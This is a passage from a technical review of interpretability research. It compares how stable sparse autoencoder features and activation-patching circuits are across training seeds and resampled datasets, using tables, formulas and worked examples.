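| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

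ReLU SAEs have no fixed limit on the number of active features. Instead, their training loss penalizes the total strength of the feature activations. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature. HierarchicalTopK SAEs are trained to reconstruct the model's activations well at several values of $k$ at once.

ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable, but they reconstructed the activations less well than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. Poorer reconstruction does not explain all the difference in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 had almost the same explained variance, but the TopK SAE had about nine times as many unstable features. JumpReLU also matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features. Among TopK SAEs, a higher $k$ improved reconstruction but reduced stability. Paulo and Belrose also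 found that overlap between seeds falls as $k$ rises.

The dictionary's width (its number of features) also matters. Peng and colleagues trained one additional SAE at each of three widths, using embeddings from Google's Gemini. The share of features with a match in the other seed was 91.8% at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had a $k$ of 64 instead of 32, so width may not account for the whole drop. The 93.3% match rate at a width of 15 in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* fits the trend, although those SAEs were trained on whole sentences from a different model.

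As the dictionary widened in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856, even though the share of features that matched fell. A wider dictionary therefore gives an auditor more features that replicate, but less reason to trust that any given feature will.

The trend with width does not hold in every case. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. At the smaller width, only 3.1% of features were unstable at layer 10 of GPT-2, so depth also made a difference. An auditor would need results from a similar model and layer to predict much from width.

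Longer training seems to make features of intermediate stability more reliable without removing the unstable group. In the main GPT-2 setup, the unstable share fell early in training, then leveled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The stable share kept rising slowly. Paulo and Belrose found a similar limit when they added seeds instead of tokens. About 35% of the features in a typical Pythia SAE were missing from all eight others, and the trend suggested that some would remain unique however many SAEs they trained. Their figure is higher partly because their matching rule was stricter.

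### The dispute over TopK

Paulo and Belrose agree with Gerasimov and colleagues that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Among the seven types of SAE they compared on Pythia-160M, TopK (at about 0.80) and the closely related BatchTopK had the highest average cosine similarity between matched features. On artificial data with 16 known features, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

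Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. Suppose that no set of $2k$ or fewer features in a dictionary $A$ is linearly dependent, meaning that none of the features in the set is a combination of the others. This is called the spark condition. If two different codes $f$ and $f'$, each with at most $k$ active features, produced the same activation, then

$$A f = A f' \quad \Rightarrow \quad A(f - f') = 0$$

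The difference $f - f'$ involves at most $2k$ features, so those features would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption. Each activation therefore has only one description that uses $k$ features. By an existing theorem, if two dictionaries meet the condition and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset, they must contain the same features, apart from their order and scale. Song and colleagues prove that a TopK SAE meets the condition if it reconstructs its data perfectly and every possible code with up to $k$ active features occurs in the data.

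Real SAEs fall far short of these requirements. The main TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem's guarantee also assumes a dataset of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples for a dictionary of $n$ features, which is about $10^{363}$ for 16,384 features and a $k$ of 64. Fewer may be enough in practice, since Song and colleagues got their result of 0.97 with 50,000 examples, while the formula gives 940,800.

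The argument is also compatible with the synthetic model of Gerasimov and colleagues. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 features in the plane violate the spark condition, and the theorem guarantees agreement only for dictionaries that satisfy it.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting measurements. The ReLU SAE that Song and colleagues trained had many features that almost never fired, which lowered its average cosine. They also chose each SAE type's settings for the highest consistency, whereas the other two studies compared SAEs with similar numbers of active features. This difference may have affected the ranking. The artificial data favored TopK because every example had exactly as many active features as the SAE allowed. Both comparisons that favored ReLU used GPT-2, so the choice of language model may also have contributed.

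The studies differ less on how stable TopK SAEs are than on how they rank against other types. About 83% of the matched pairs in Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had a cosine above 0.58, roughly in line with Gerasimov and colleagues' average of 75% above 0.7. SAE type is therefore a poor guide to stability unless an auditor also knows how many features are active and how many never fire.

### Training SAEs to be more stable

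*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes the training method to make features more reproducible. It builds on the alignment score, which is the inner product of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors and can be computed from a single SAE. In ordinary SAEs, many features score near 1 and others near 0. The score had a correlation of 0.65 with a feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in another SAE, so it explains about 42% of the variation in that similarity.

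Brzozowski and Chung then forced every feature to score exactly 1. In SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training and almost eliminated features that never fire. But the score can no longer be used as a diagnostic, because it is the same for every feature.

Another approach, tested by Jedryszek and Crook (2026) in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, adds a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features still alive after training, the share that replicated under a strict rule rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the features dead. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number that replicated rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from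 the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of that size.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several runs. They removed duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often, and used these as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations almost as well. Some features became less reproducible during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction even though each one has little effect. The method needs several SAEs, so it does not help an auditor who has only one.

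Apparent gains in stability can also come from initialization. Archetypal SAEs, which build their features from examples in the training data, had seemed much more stable than other types. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the runs sharing the same initial features, a problem similar to the shared seed in Gemma Scope.

### Whether matching features have the same effect

A match between decoder vectors shows that two features point in a similar direction, but not that they fire on the same inputs or that removing them has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings and matched a sample of features one-to-one across seeds, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

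For each pair, Li removed (or "ablated") the first feature's contribution from one layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output. Li then did the same with the matching feature from the other SAE, which gave a change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two changes over a set of images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, so that the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. Among the real matches, the share that passed ranged from 12% to 70%, and every passing pair had a cosine above 0.7 for both its decoder and encoder vectors. Many pairs above that threshold still failed:

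| Setting | All pairs that passed | Pairs above 0.7 | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Li's formula for the error at the edited layer helps to explain why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

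Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even at the best possible $r$, the error is at least $1 - c^2\rho^2$. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 that fire in the same pattern therefore have an error of at least 0.51. An error of 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87, and a higher one if the activation patterns differ.

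In practice the cut-off was even higher. The rule that best predicted the outcome from the vectors alone required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. It was wrong for 57–86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule using the error at the edited layer was wrong for 23–34. Both rules require a second SAE, but neither requires running the rest of the model for every feature.

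These results come from image models and from SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so the pass rates may not apply to language models. The limit on the error at the edited layer follows from geometry, so it applies to any SAE. A high probability that a feature will reappear at a threshold of 0.7 therefore does not show that an edit based on that feature will work with its counterpart from another run.

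If unstable features are different mixtures of the same directions, a combination of several features from the second SAE might reproduce the effect of a feature that has no close match. Li also tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each original feature's contribution. In each setting, between 544 and 2,048 pairs had a cosine of 0.7 or less for either vector, and at most 11 of them passed with this replacement. The two SAEs may still share the same subspace, since a fixed combination works only if the features also fire on the right tokens, but recovering the subspace was not enough to reproduce what the original feature did.

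## Predicting feature stability from one dictionary: neighbor crowding

The classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues fitted to decoder vectors works only on models whose activations have the same number of dimensions. In November 2026, Lim and colleagues instead used six simpler statistics that can be computed for a model of any width.

### Design and labels

Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the middle layer of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. They used three seeds at each of three values of $k$ (64, 128 and 256), and trained each SAE on a billion tokens. Under many-to-one matching, a feature counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs with the same $k$, and unstable if it had a match in neither.

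Features that matched in only one received no label. They made up about 13% of the features that fired often enough to analyze at $k = 64$, and about 18% in a later experiment on GPT-2.

The three runs shared a data order, so only the initial weights varied. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives evidence that data order matters too. Li trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M in eight runs, two of which had the same initial weights and differed only in how the training data was shuffled within blocks of a million activations. At a strict cosine threshold of 0.9, the overlap between these two runs was only 0.300, compared with 0.198 between runs that differed in both initial weights and shuffling. Some of the features that Lim and colleagues call stable would therefore probably fail to match if the data order also changed.

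### The six statistics

Neighbor crowding measures how close a feature is to the other features in its own dictionary. It is the average cosine between the feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors:

$$\text{crowding}_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \in N_i} \cos(a_i, a_j)$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to feature $i$. For a small example, take four features in three dimensions and use the two nearest neighbors instead of ten:

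$$a_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad a_2 = (0.96, 0.28, 0), \quad a_3 = (0.8, 0.6, 0), \quad a_4 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$$

| | Cosine with $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | – | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| $a_2$ | 0.96 | – | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| $a_3$ | 0.80 | 0.94 | – | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| $a_4$ | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.36 | – | 0.26 |

The first three features are crowded and $a_4$ is isolated. Features in a real dictionary have much more room. If 8,192 decoder vectors pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, each would have a crowding of about 0.15. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their dictionaries, so a crowded feature is not simply one that the SAE has learned several times.

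The other five statistics describe how a feature fires and how it detects its inputs. The table shows how well each statistic predicted stability by itself at a $k$ of 64, and how much the AUROC of the full set fell without it:

| Statistic | Definition | AUROC alone | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | Average cosine to the ten nearest decoder vectors | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Increase in squared error when the feature is set to zero, averaged over tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
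| Mean activation | Average strength when the feature fires (logarithm) | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature fires (logarithm) | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Constant added to the feature's score before the SAE picks the top $k$ | 0.545 | 0.004 |

### How well they predict stability

A logistic regression on all six statistics reached an AUROC of 0.869, averaged over the three choices of anchor. To check the procedure, Lim and colleagues shuffled the stability labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, and the average AUROC fell to 0.50.

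Crowding alone reached 0.816, and adding frequency raised this only to 0.818. Crowding also predicted stability about equally well among rare and common features, so it is not just an indirect measure of frequency. It takes very little compute because it requires only the decoder vectors and no text.

Reconstruction contribution predicts nearly as well as crowding on its own, yet removing it from the full set costs almost nothing. The likely reason is that it largely repeats the information in mean activation. Suppose a feature with decoder vector $a$ (of length 1) fires with strength $f$, and the SAE's reconstruction leaves an error $e$. Setting the feature to zero changes the squared error by

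$$\|e + f a\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = f^2 + 2f\,(a \cdot e)$$

If the error is nearly perpendicular to $a$, the increase is close to $f^2$, so a feature's reconstruction contribution is roughly its average squared activation. The link between strong activation and stability fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features on GPT-2 more often had very high average activations.

None of the six statistics describes what a feature responds to, which can also help predict whether it recurs. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) fitted three SAEs to a transformer trained on disease histories and sorted the features by the kind of rule that described them. Features that indicated a particular event recurred most often: 77.2% appeared in at least two of the three SAEs, and 67.0% appeared in all three. Among features that responded only to combinations of diseases, 58.3% appeared in at least two. Recurrence also varied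 with how often a feature fired, but the ranges overlapped, so firing counts would separate the groups poorly there too.

Lim and colleagues repeated the comparison with five new SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, matching each anchor against four other runs instead of two. The AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857, and the advantage of the full set over frequency rose from 0.265 to 0.291, so the result does not depend on having only three seeds. Part of the gain may come from an easier test, because a feature now receives a label only if it matches in all four other runs or in none, which excludes more intermediate cases.

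### Where prediction gets harder

The statistics worked almost as well at a $k$ of 128, but much less well at 256:

| $k$ | Features that fire at least 100 times | Stable features | AUROC, all six | AUROC, frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

At $k = 256$, 69.3% of the features never fired. This accounts for only part of the drop in stability, since just 16% of the features that did fire were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the 0.7 threshold with one based on the similarity of randomly chosen features. The share of features with a match at $k = 256$ rose to 12.6–15%, still far below the 65.7–83.5% at the two lower values of $k$.

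One plausible cause is that 256 is half the number of dimensions in the activations. With so many features available on every token, very different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the same data. Crowding may also vary less, which would give a classifier less to use. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with twice as many features on the same layer of the same model, and measured the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors. This average fell from 0.043 at a $k$ of 40 to 0.035 at 320, the value expected for random directions.

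Their results also point to a limit of crowding, which can rank the features within a new SAE but does not show how many of them will replicate. Without their penalty on large weights, fewer than 10% of the features had a match in another seed at a threshold of 0.7, at every $k$ they tried, including 40 and 80. Lim and colleagues found that 64% were stable at a $k$ of 64, although their rule was stricter because it required a match in both other runs. The larger dictionary may explain some of the gap, but other differences in training probably contributed.

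### Why crowded features recur

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because no other feature in the dictionary can replace one that is far from all the others, so every run should have to learn it. Crowded features should have been free to rotate within the space they share, like those in the synthetic plane of Gerasimov and colleagues.

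One explanation from Lim and colleagues is that SAEs place many features in the regions where the language model represents important concepts, and that every run needs those features. Isolated features might then be accidents of the initial weights. The researchers relate this to the idea that neural networks converge on similar local relationships between inputs, but describe the comparison as an analogy, not a test.

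Another possibility is that crowded features only appear to recur. If every run puts features in the same region, a crowded feature could match a different feature that happens to be nearby. In the small example above, suppose another run learned only one feature in the crowded region, with direction (0.96, 0.28, 0). It would match $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ with cosines of 0.96, 1.00 and 0.94, so all three would count as replicating. The isolated $a_4$ would count only if the run also learned a separate feature close to it.

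To check whether dense packing alone could produce the result, Lim and colleagues reused their comparison with a randomly rotated dictionary. No feature had a match there, so they labeled the features most similar to the rotated dictionary "stable", keeping the share of stable features the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels at chance (AUROC 0.501).

This shows that crowded features do not automatically have closer matches in any dense dictionary. They could still be matching arbitrary neighbors, however. Such false matches would require both SAEs to be crowded in the same places, and the rotation moves the second SAE's crowded regions away from those of the first, so this test cannot rule them out.

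Comparing when the features fire is a better test. For each stable feature, Lim and colleagues measured the correlation between its activations and those of its best match in the other run. The median was 0.90 at $k$ values of 64 and 128. It was at most 0.03 for the second-best match, for the feature's nearest neighbor in its own dictionary, and for a random feature that fired equally often. At a $k$ of 64, the correlation was higher among the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than among the most isolated tenth (0.87), the opposite of what false matches would produce. When the researchers also required a correlation of at least 0.5 with the match in both other runs, the AUROC was 0.872, almost the same as before.

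This is strong evidence that crowded features have real counterparts. It is weaker evidence that they correspond to important concepts, because an SAE can make the same mistake in every run. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed how this could happen, using artificial data with known features. In one experiment, the data had five perpendicular features, one of which tended to occur with each of the other four. On average, two features were active at a time. An SAE that could use two features per example learned all five correctly. When an SAE started from the correct solution but could use only 1.8 features per example on average, its versions of the other four each absorbed part of the feature they tended to occur with.

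Mixing of this kind makes features more crowded. For example, if two perpendicular features of length 1 each absorb half a unit of a third, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.2. Mixing can also lower the reconstruction error. In a larger experiment with 50 features, an SAE that mixed features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same sparsity. Training therefore moves away from the correct features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this does not depend on the initial weights. Some crowded features could be mixtures that every run learns, which would pass the activation test because their counterparts are mixed in the same way.

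Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat a high average similarity between decoder vectors as a warning sign, whereas Lim and colleagues found that high crowding predicts stability. These results are compatible because average similarity is used to compare whole dictionaries trained at different levels of sparsity, while crowding is used to compare features within one dictionary. Also, a feature that replicates may still be wrong.

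### Whether matched features do the same thing

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that firing on the same tokens does not prove that two features play the same causal role in the model. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, so checking activations adds information that decoder vectors cannot provide. Two features with identical decoder vectors might never fire together, and two with perpendicular decoder vectors might always do so.

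If the later layers of the model respond linearly, the similarity between the effects of removing two features is

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho \cdot \cos(J a_i, J b_j)$$

Here $\rho$ is the similarity of the two features' activations, and the matrix $J$ describes how a small change at the SAE's layer changes the model's output. The cosine after multiplying by $J$ cannot exceed 1, so the effects can be at most as similar as the activations, and may be less similar. For example, an activation similarity of 0.90 and a cosine of 0.8 give a causal similarity of 0.72. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a similar limit for later layers that do not respond linearly, but it holds only for small changes and uses a weighted version of $\rho$.

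Li's ablation experiments on image models suggest that activation similarity is still a good guide to whether two features have similar effects. Li made copies of SAEs that kept every decoder vector but reassigned the encoder vectors to different features. All 640 pairs of features had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, yet none had similar enough effects to pass. Among real matches, a rule based only on activation similarity mispredicted whether 41–57 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting would pass, compared with 56–81 for the rule based on decoder and encoder vectors.

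However, many of the features that Lim and colleagues label stable would probably fail Li's test. By Li's formula for the error at the edited layer, a pair with an activation similarity of 0.90 needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 to keep the error within 0.25. Half of the matched pairs on Pythia-70M had an activation correlation of 0.90 or less, and for features that rarely fire, this correlation is nearly the same as Li's activation similarity. The average best-match cosine was only 0.79, although this average includes unstable features.

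### Transfer to other models

Researchers also have to fit this classifier on labels from several runs, so it saves compute only if they can reuse it elsewhere. Lim and colleagues therefore applied classifiers fitted on Pythia-70M to other SAEs without refitting the classifiers' weights.

A classifier fitted on one seed's SAE worked almost perfectly on another's, with an AUROC within 0.0013 of a classifier fitted directly on the second SAE. To test transfer between language models, the researchers trained three SAEs on each of three larger models, always at the middle layer and with a $k$ of 64:

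| Target model | Training tokens | Source scaling | Target scaling | Fitted on the target | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 billion | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410M | 500 million | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 million | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

Transfer to the larger Pythia models cost at most 0.015. On GPT-2, the result depended on how the researchers scaled the statistics. The six statistics have very different units, so the classifier first standardizes them. It subtracts each statistic's mean $\mu_m$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and then adds up the results using the fitted weights $w_m$:

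$$\text{score} = \sum_m w_m \, \frac{s_m - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Source scaling uses the means and standard deviations from Pythia-70M, while target scaling computes them on the new model and needs no stability labels from it.

Using the wrong standard deviation can change the ranking of features because it changes how much each statistic counts toward the score. Using the wrong mean adds the same amount to every feature's score, so the ranking stays the same. The spread of reconstruction contribution was 142 times as large in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. Because this statistic is a squared quantity, activations about 12 times as strong would be enough to produce that difference. Part of the difference probably comes from the first position of each text, where the size of the activation is 9 times the median in Pythia-70M and 34 times the median in GPT-2.

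An AUROC of 0.414 is worse than guessing, so the classifier tended to rank unstable features above stable ones. A small negative weight would be enough to cause this. Suppose the classifier gives crowding a weight of 2 and reconstruction contribution a weight of −0.1. (Regression can assign such a weight to a useful statistic when another one, here mean activation, carries nearly the same information.) Now take a stable feature that is one standard deviation above average on both statistics and an unstable feature that is one below on both:

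| | Stable feature | Unstable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scaling | 2 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 | 2 × (−1) − 0.1 × (−1) = −1.9 |
| Contribution 142 times too large | 2 × 1 − 0.1 × 142 = −12.2 | 2 × (−1) − 0.1 × (−142) = 12.2 |

These invented weights show how a statistic that barely mattered on the original model can reverse the ranking on another. With target scaling, the AUROC on GPT-2 rose to 0.772.

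Source scaling sometimes works better than target scaling. Lim and colleagues also fitted a classifier on SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and applied it to SAEs trained on a billion. The classifier reached 0.697 with source scaling and 0.630 with target scaling, the latter barely better than frequency alone. An auditor without labels for the new SAE could not tell which scaling worked better.

The statistics were already informative early in training: a classifier fitted and tested at 50 million tokens reached an AUROC of 0.937. But only 15% of the labeled features were stable then, compared with 76% at a billion tokens. The early classifier therefore learns to find the few stable features, which is a different task from finding the unstable minority later in training. As a result, researchers cannot save much compute by fitting the classifier on short training runs for use on longer ones.

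All the successful transfers were between TopK SAEs at the middle layers of small language models. Lim and colleagues did not test other layers, other types of SAE or retrained copies of the language models.

Crowding by itself avoids some of these difficulties, because an auditor can rank features by it without fitting weights or choosing a scaling, as long as the direction of the relationship is the same as in these experiments. Using crowding alone reduces accuracy, however. It was again the best single statistic on GPT-2, but its AUROC there was 0.698, compared with 0.816 on Pythia-70M.

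## Circuits under bootstrap resampling

Neighbor crowding uses the geometry of a trained dictionary. For circuits, researchers have mostly resampled the prompts, which an auditor can do with a single model.

### How researchers find a circuit

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", a language model should continue with "Anna". To find the connections that matter, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted version with different names, and record what each component passes on to later ones. Then they run the clean prompt again, but give one connection (an edge) the value it had in the corrupted run. The edge's score on prompt $x$ is the resulting change in the output:

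$$S_e(x) = Y_{\text{patched}}(x) - Y(x)$$

For IOI, $Y$ is how strongly the model favors "Anna" over "Tom". If patching an edge barely changes $Y$, the edge probably carries little information needed for the task. Researchers average each edge's effect over all the prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

Exact scoring takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the exact method runs the model twice for every edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million times for 100 prompts. Most studies therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes in the activations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations. EAP-IG instead uses the average gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is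 Rotation*, compared estimates of both kinds with the measured effects of removing each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. The correlation was 0.05 with a single gradient and 0.98 with averaged gradients.

Even with exact scores, the choice of prompts affects which edges make the cut. Here are invented scores (ignoring signs) for four edges on four prompts:

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
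|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9.0 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A circuit made of the top two edges contains A and B. A bootstrap dataset might contain prompt 1 once, prompt 2 twice and prompt 4 once. The average for B is then 3.25 and the average for C is 4.5, so the circuit becomes A and C. C replaces B in about a third of all possible bootstrap datasets, while A is always in the circuit and D never is. The two circuits share one edge out of three, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. Averaged over all pairs of bootstrap circuits, including identical ones, the index is about 0.70.

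If the scores kept the same spread, increasing the number of prompts to 200 would make B beat C about 39 times out of 40. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) provides evidence of a similar effect in real circuits. It reports on circuits in a vision transformer, found 20 times per image class from different sets of 128 examples. Their stability rose steadily with the number of examples.

### How far the edges move

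Méloux and colleagues first measured how much edge scores vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often close to half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. For example, if the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10%. An error of that size matters little for an edge far above the cut-off, but it can reorder edges close to it.

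They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets for each of three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta, and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. For comparison, the researchers also drew fresh datasets from the same source and paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The results for each task and model varied widely:

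| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
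| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The three overall averages cover different sets of cases, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. On the five cases common to all three methods, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap is wider than in the overall averages.

The gap is also strange, because a bootstrap is meant to estimate how much a result would change with a fresh dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with fresh datasets. The experiments therefore probably differed in more than the type of resampling. For instance, larger fresh datasets would produce both patterns. The figure of 0.561 is good evidence that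 circuits can change a lot, but a poor estimate of how much they typically change.

The choice of method can affect a circuit even more than the data does. On Greater-Than, one variant of EAP-IG gave the instruction-tuned Llama model a circuit of 28 edges. Another variant, which took the median score instead of the sum and replaced activations in a different way, gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they did about equally well, with errors on 19% and 20% of inputs. On IOI, a circuit of nine edges and one of six shared a single edge, but both disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so neither explained much.

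When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, they got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any of them, and only a few appeared in more than 80%. The search therefore narrows the candidates considerably but rarely returns the same set of edges.

They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement would pass. The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Two circuits of $n$ edges that differ by one swapped edge have a Jaccard index of $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is below 0.8 when $n$ is less than 9, while two circuits of 100 edges can differ by 11 swaps and still pass.

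Some circuits seem to reach this level. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how models represent whether something is alive. Three searches, each with a different seed and subset of the data, found circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, depending on how many edges the search could keep.

### Leaving out the uncertain components

If the edges near the cut-off cause most of the trouble, one remedy is to leave them out. Anani and colleagues do this with a procedure that works with any method of finding circuits. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, find a circuit using the examples that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. The inclusion probability $p_u$ of a component $u$ is how often it ends up in the circuit. The decision then depends on a threshold $\tau$:

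- if $p_u > \tau$, the component is certified as part of the circuit;
- if $p_u < 1 - \tau$, it is certified as outside the circuit;
- otherwise the procedure "abstains", and the component stays out of the final circuit.

Suppose that deletion gave the same frequencies as the bootstrap in the example above. With $\tau = 0.95$, edge A would be included and edge D excluded. Edges B and C, at roughly 67% and 33%, would be undecided, so the certified circuit would contain only A.

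The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$, a guarantee that covers a change to one image. Each search used about 20 of the 50 images in a class. On Greater-Than they reached $r = 50$ by deleting 99% of the 100 prompts, which left an average of one per search. Larger guarantees therefore require either more data or edges that matter on almost every prompt.

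In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits needed 38–75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits to answer every test prompt correctly. In an image classifier's circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided neurons responded to hands and wrists. Certified image circuits also had higher accuracy on ImageNet (95%, against 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model). The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test for each circuit used only images of its own class, so a circuit that favored that class on every image would also do well.

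To check stability, Anani and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times with different seeds for each of 100 image classes. The average overlap between two runs was 0.973. The seeds affected only the procedure, so all 40 runs used the same trained classifier and the same 50 images per class. Since each run averages over 1,000 searches, overlap between runs should be high even if the individual searches disagree a lot. The 0.973 is therefore not comparable with the 0.561 from Méloux and colleagues, who compared single searches on different bootstrap datasets.

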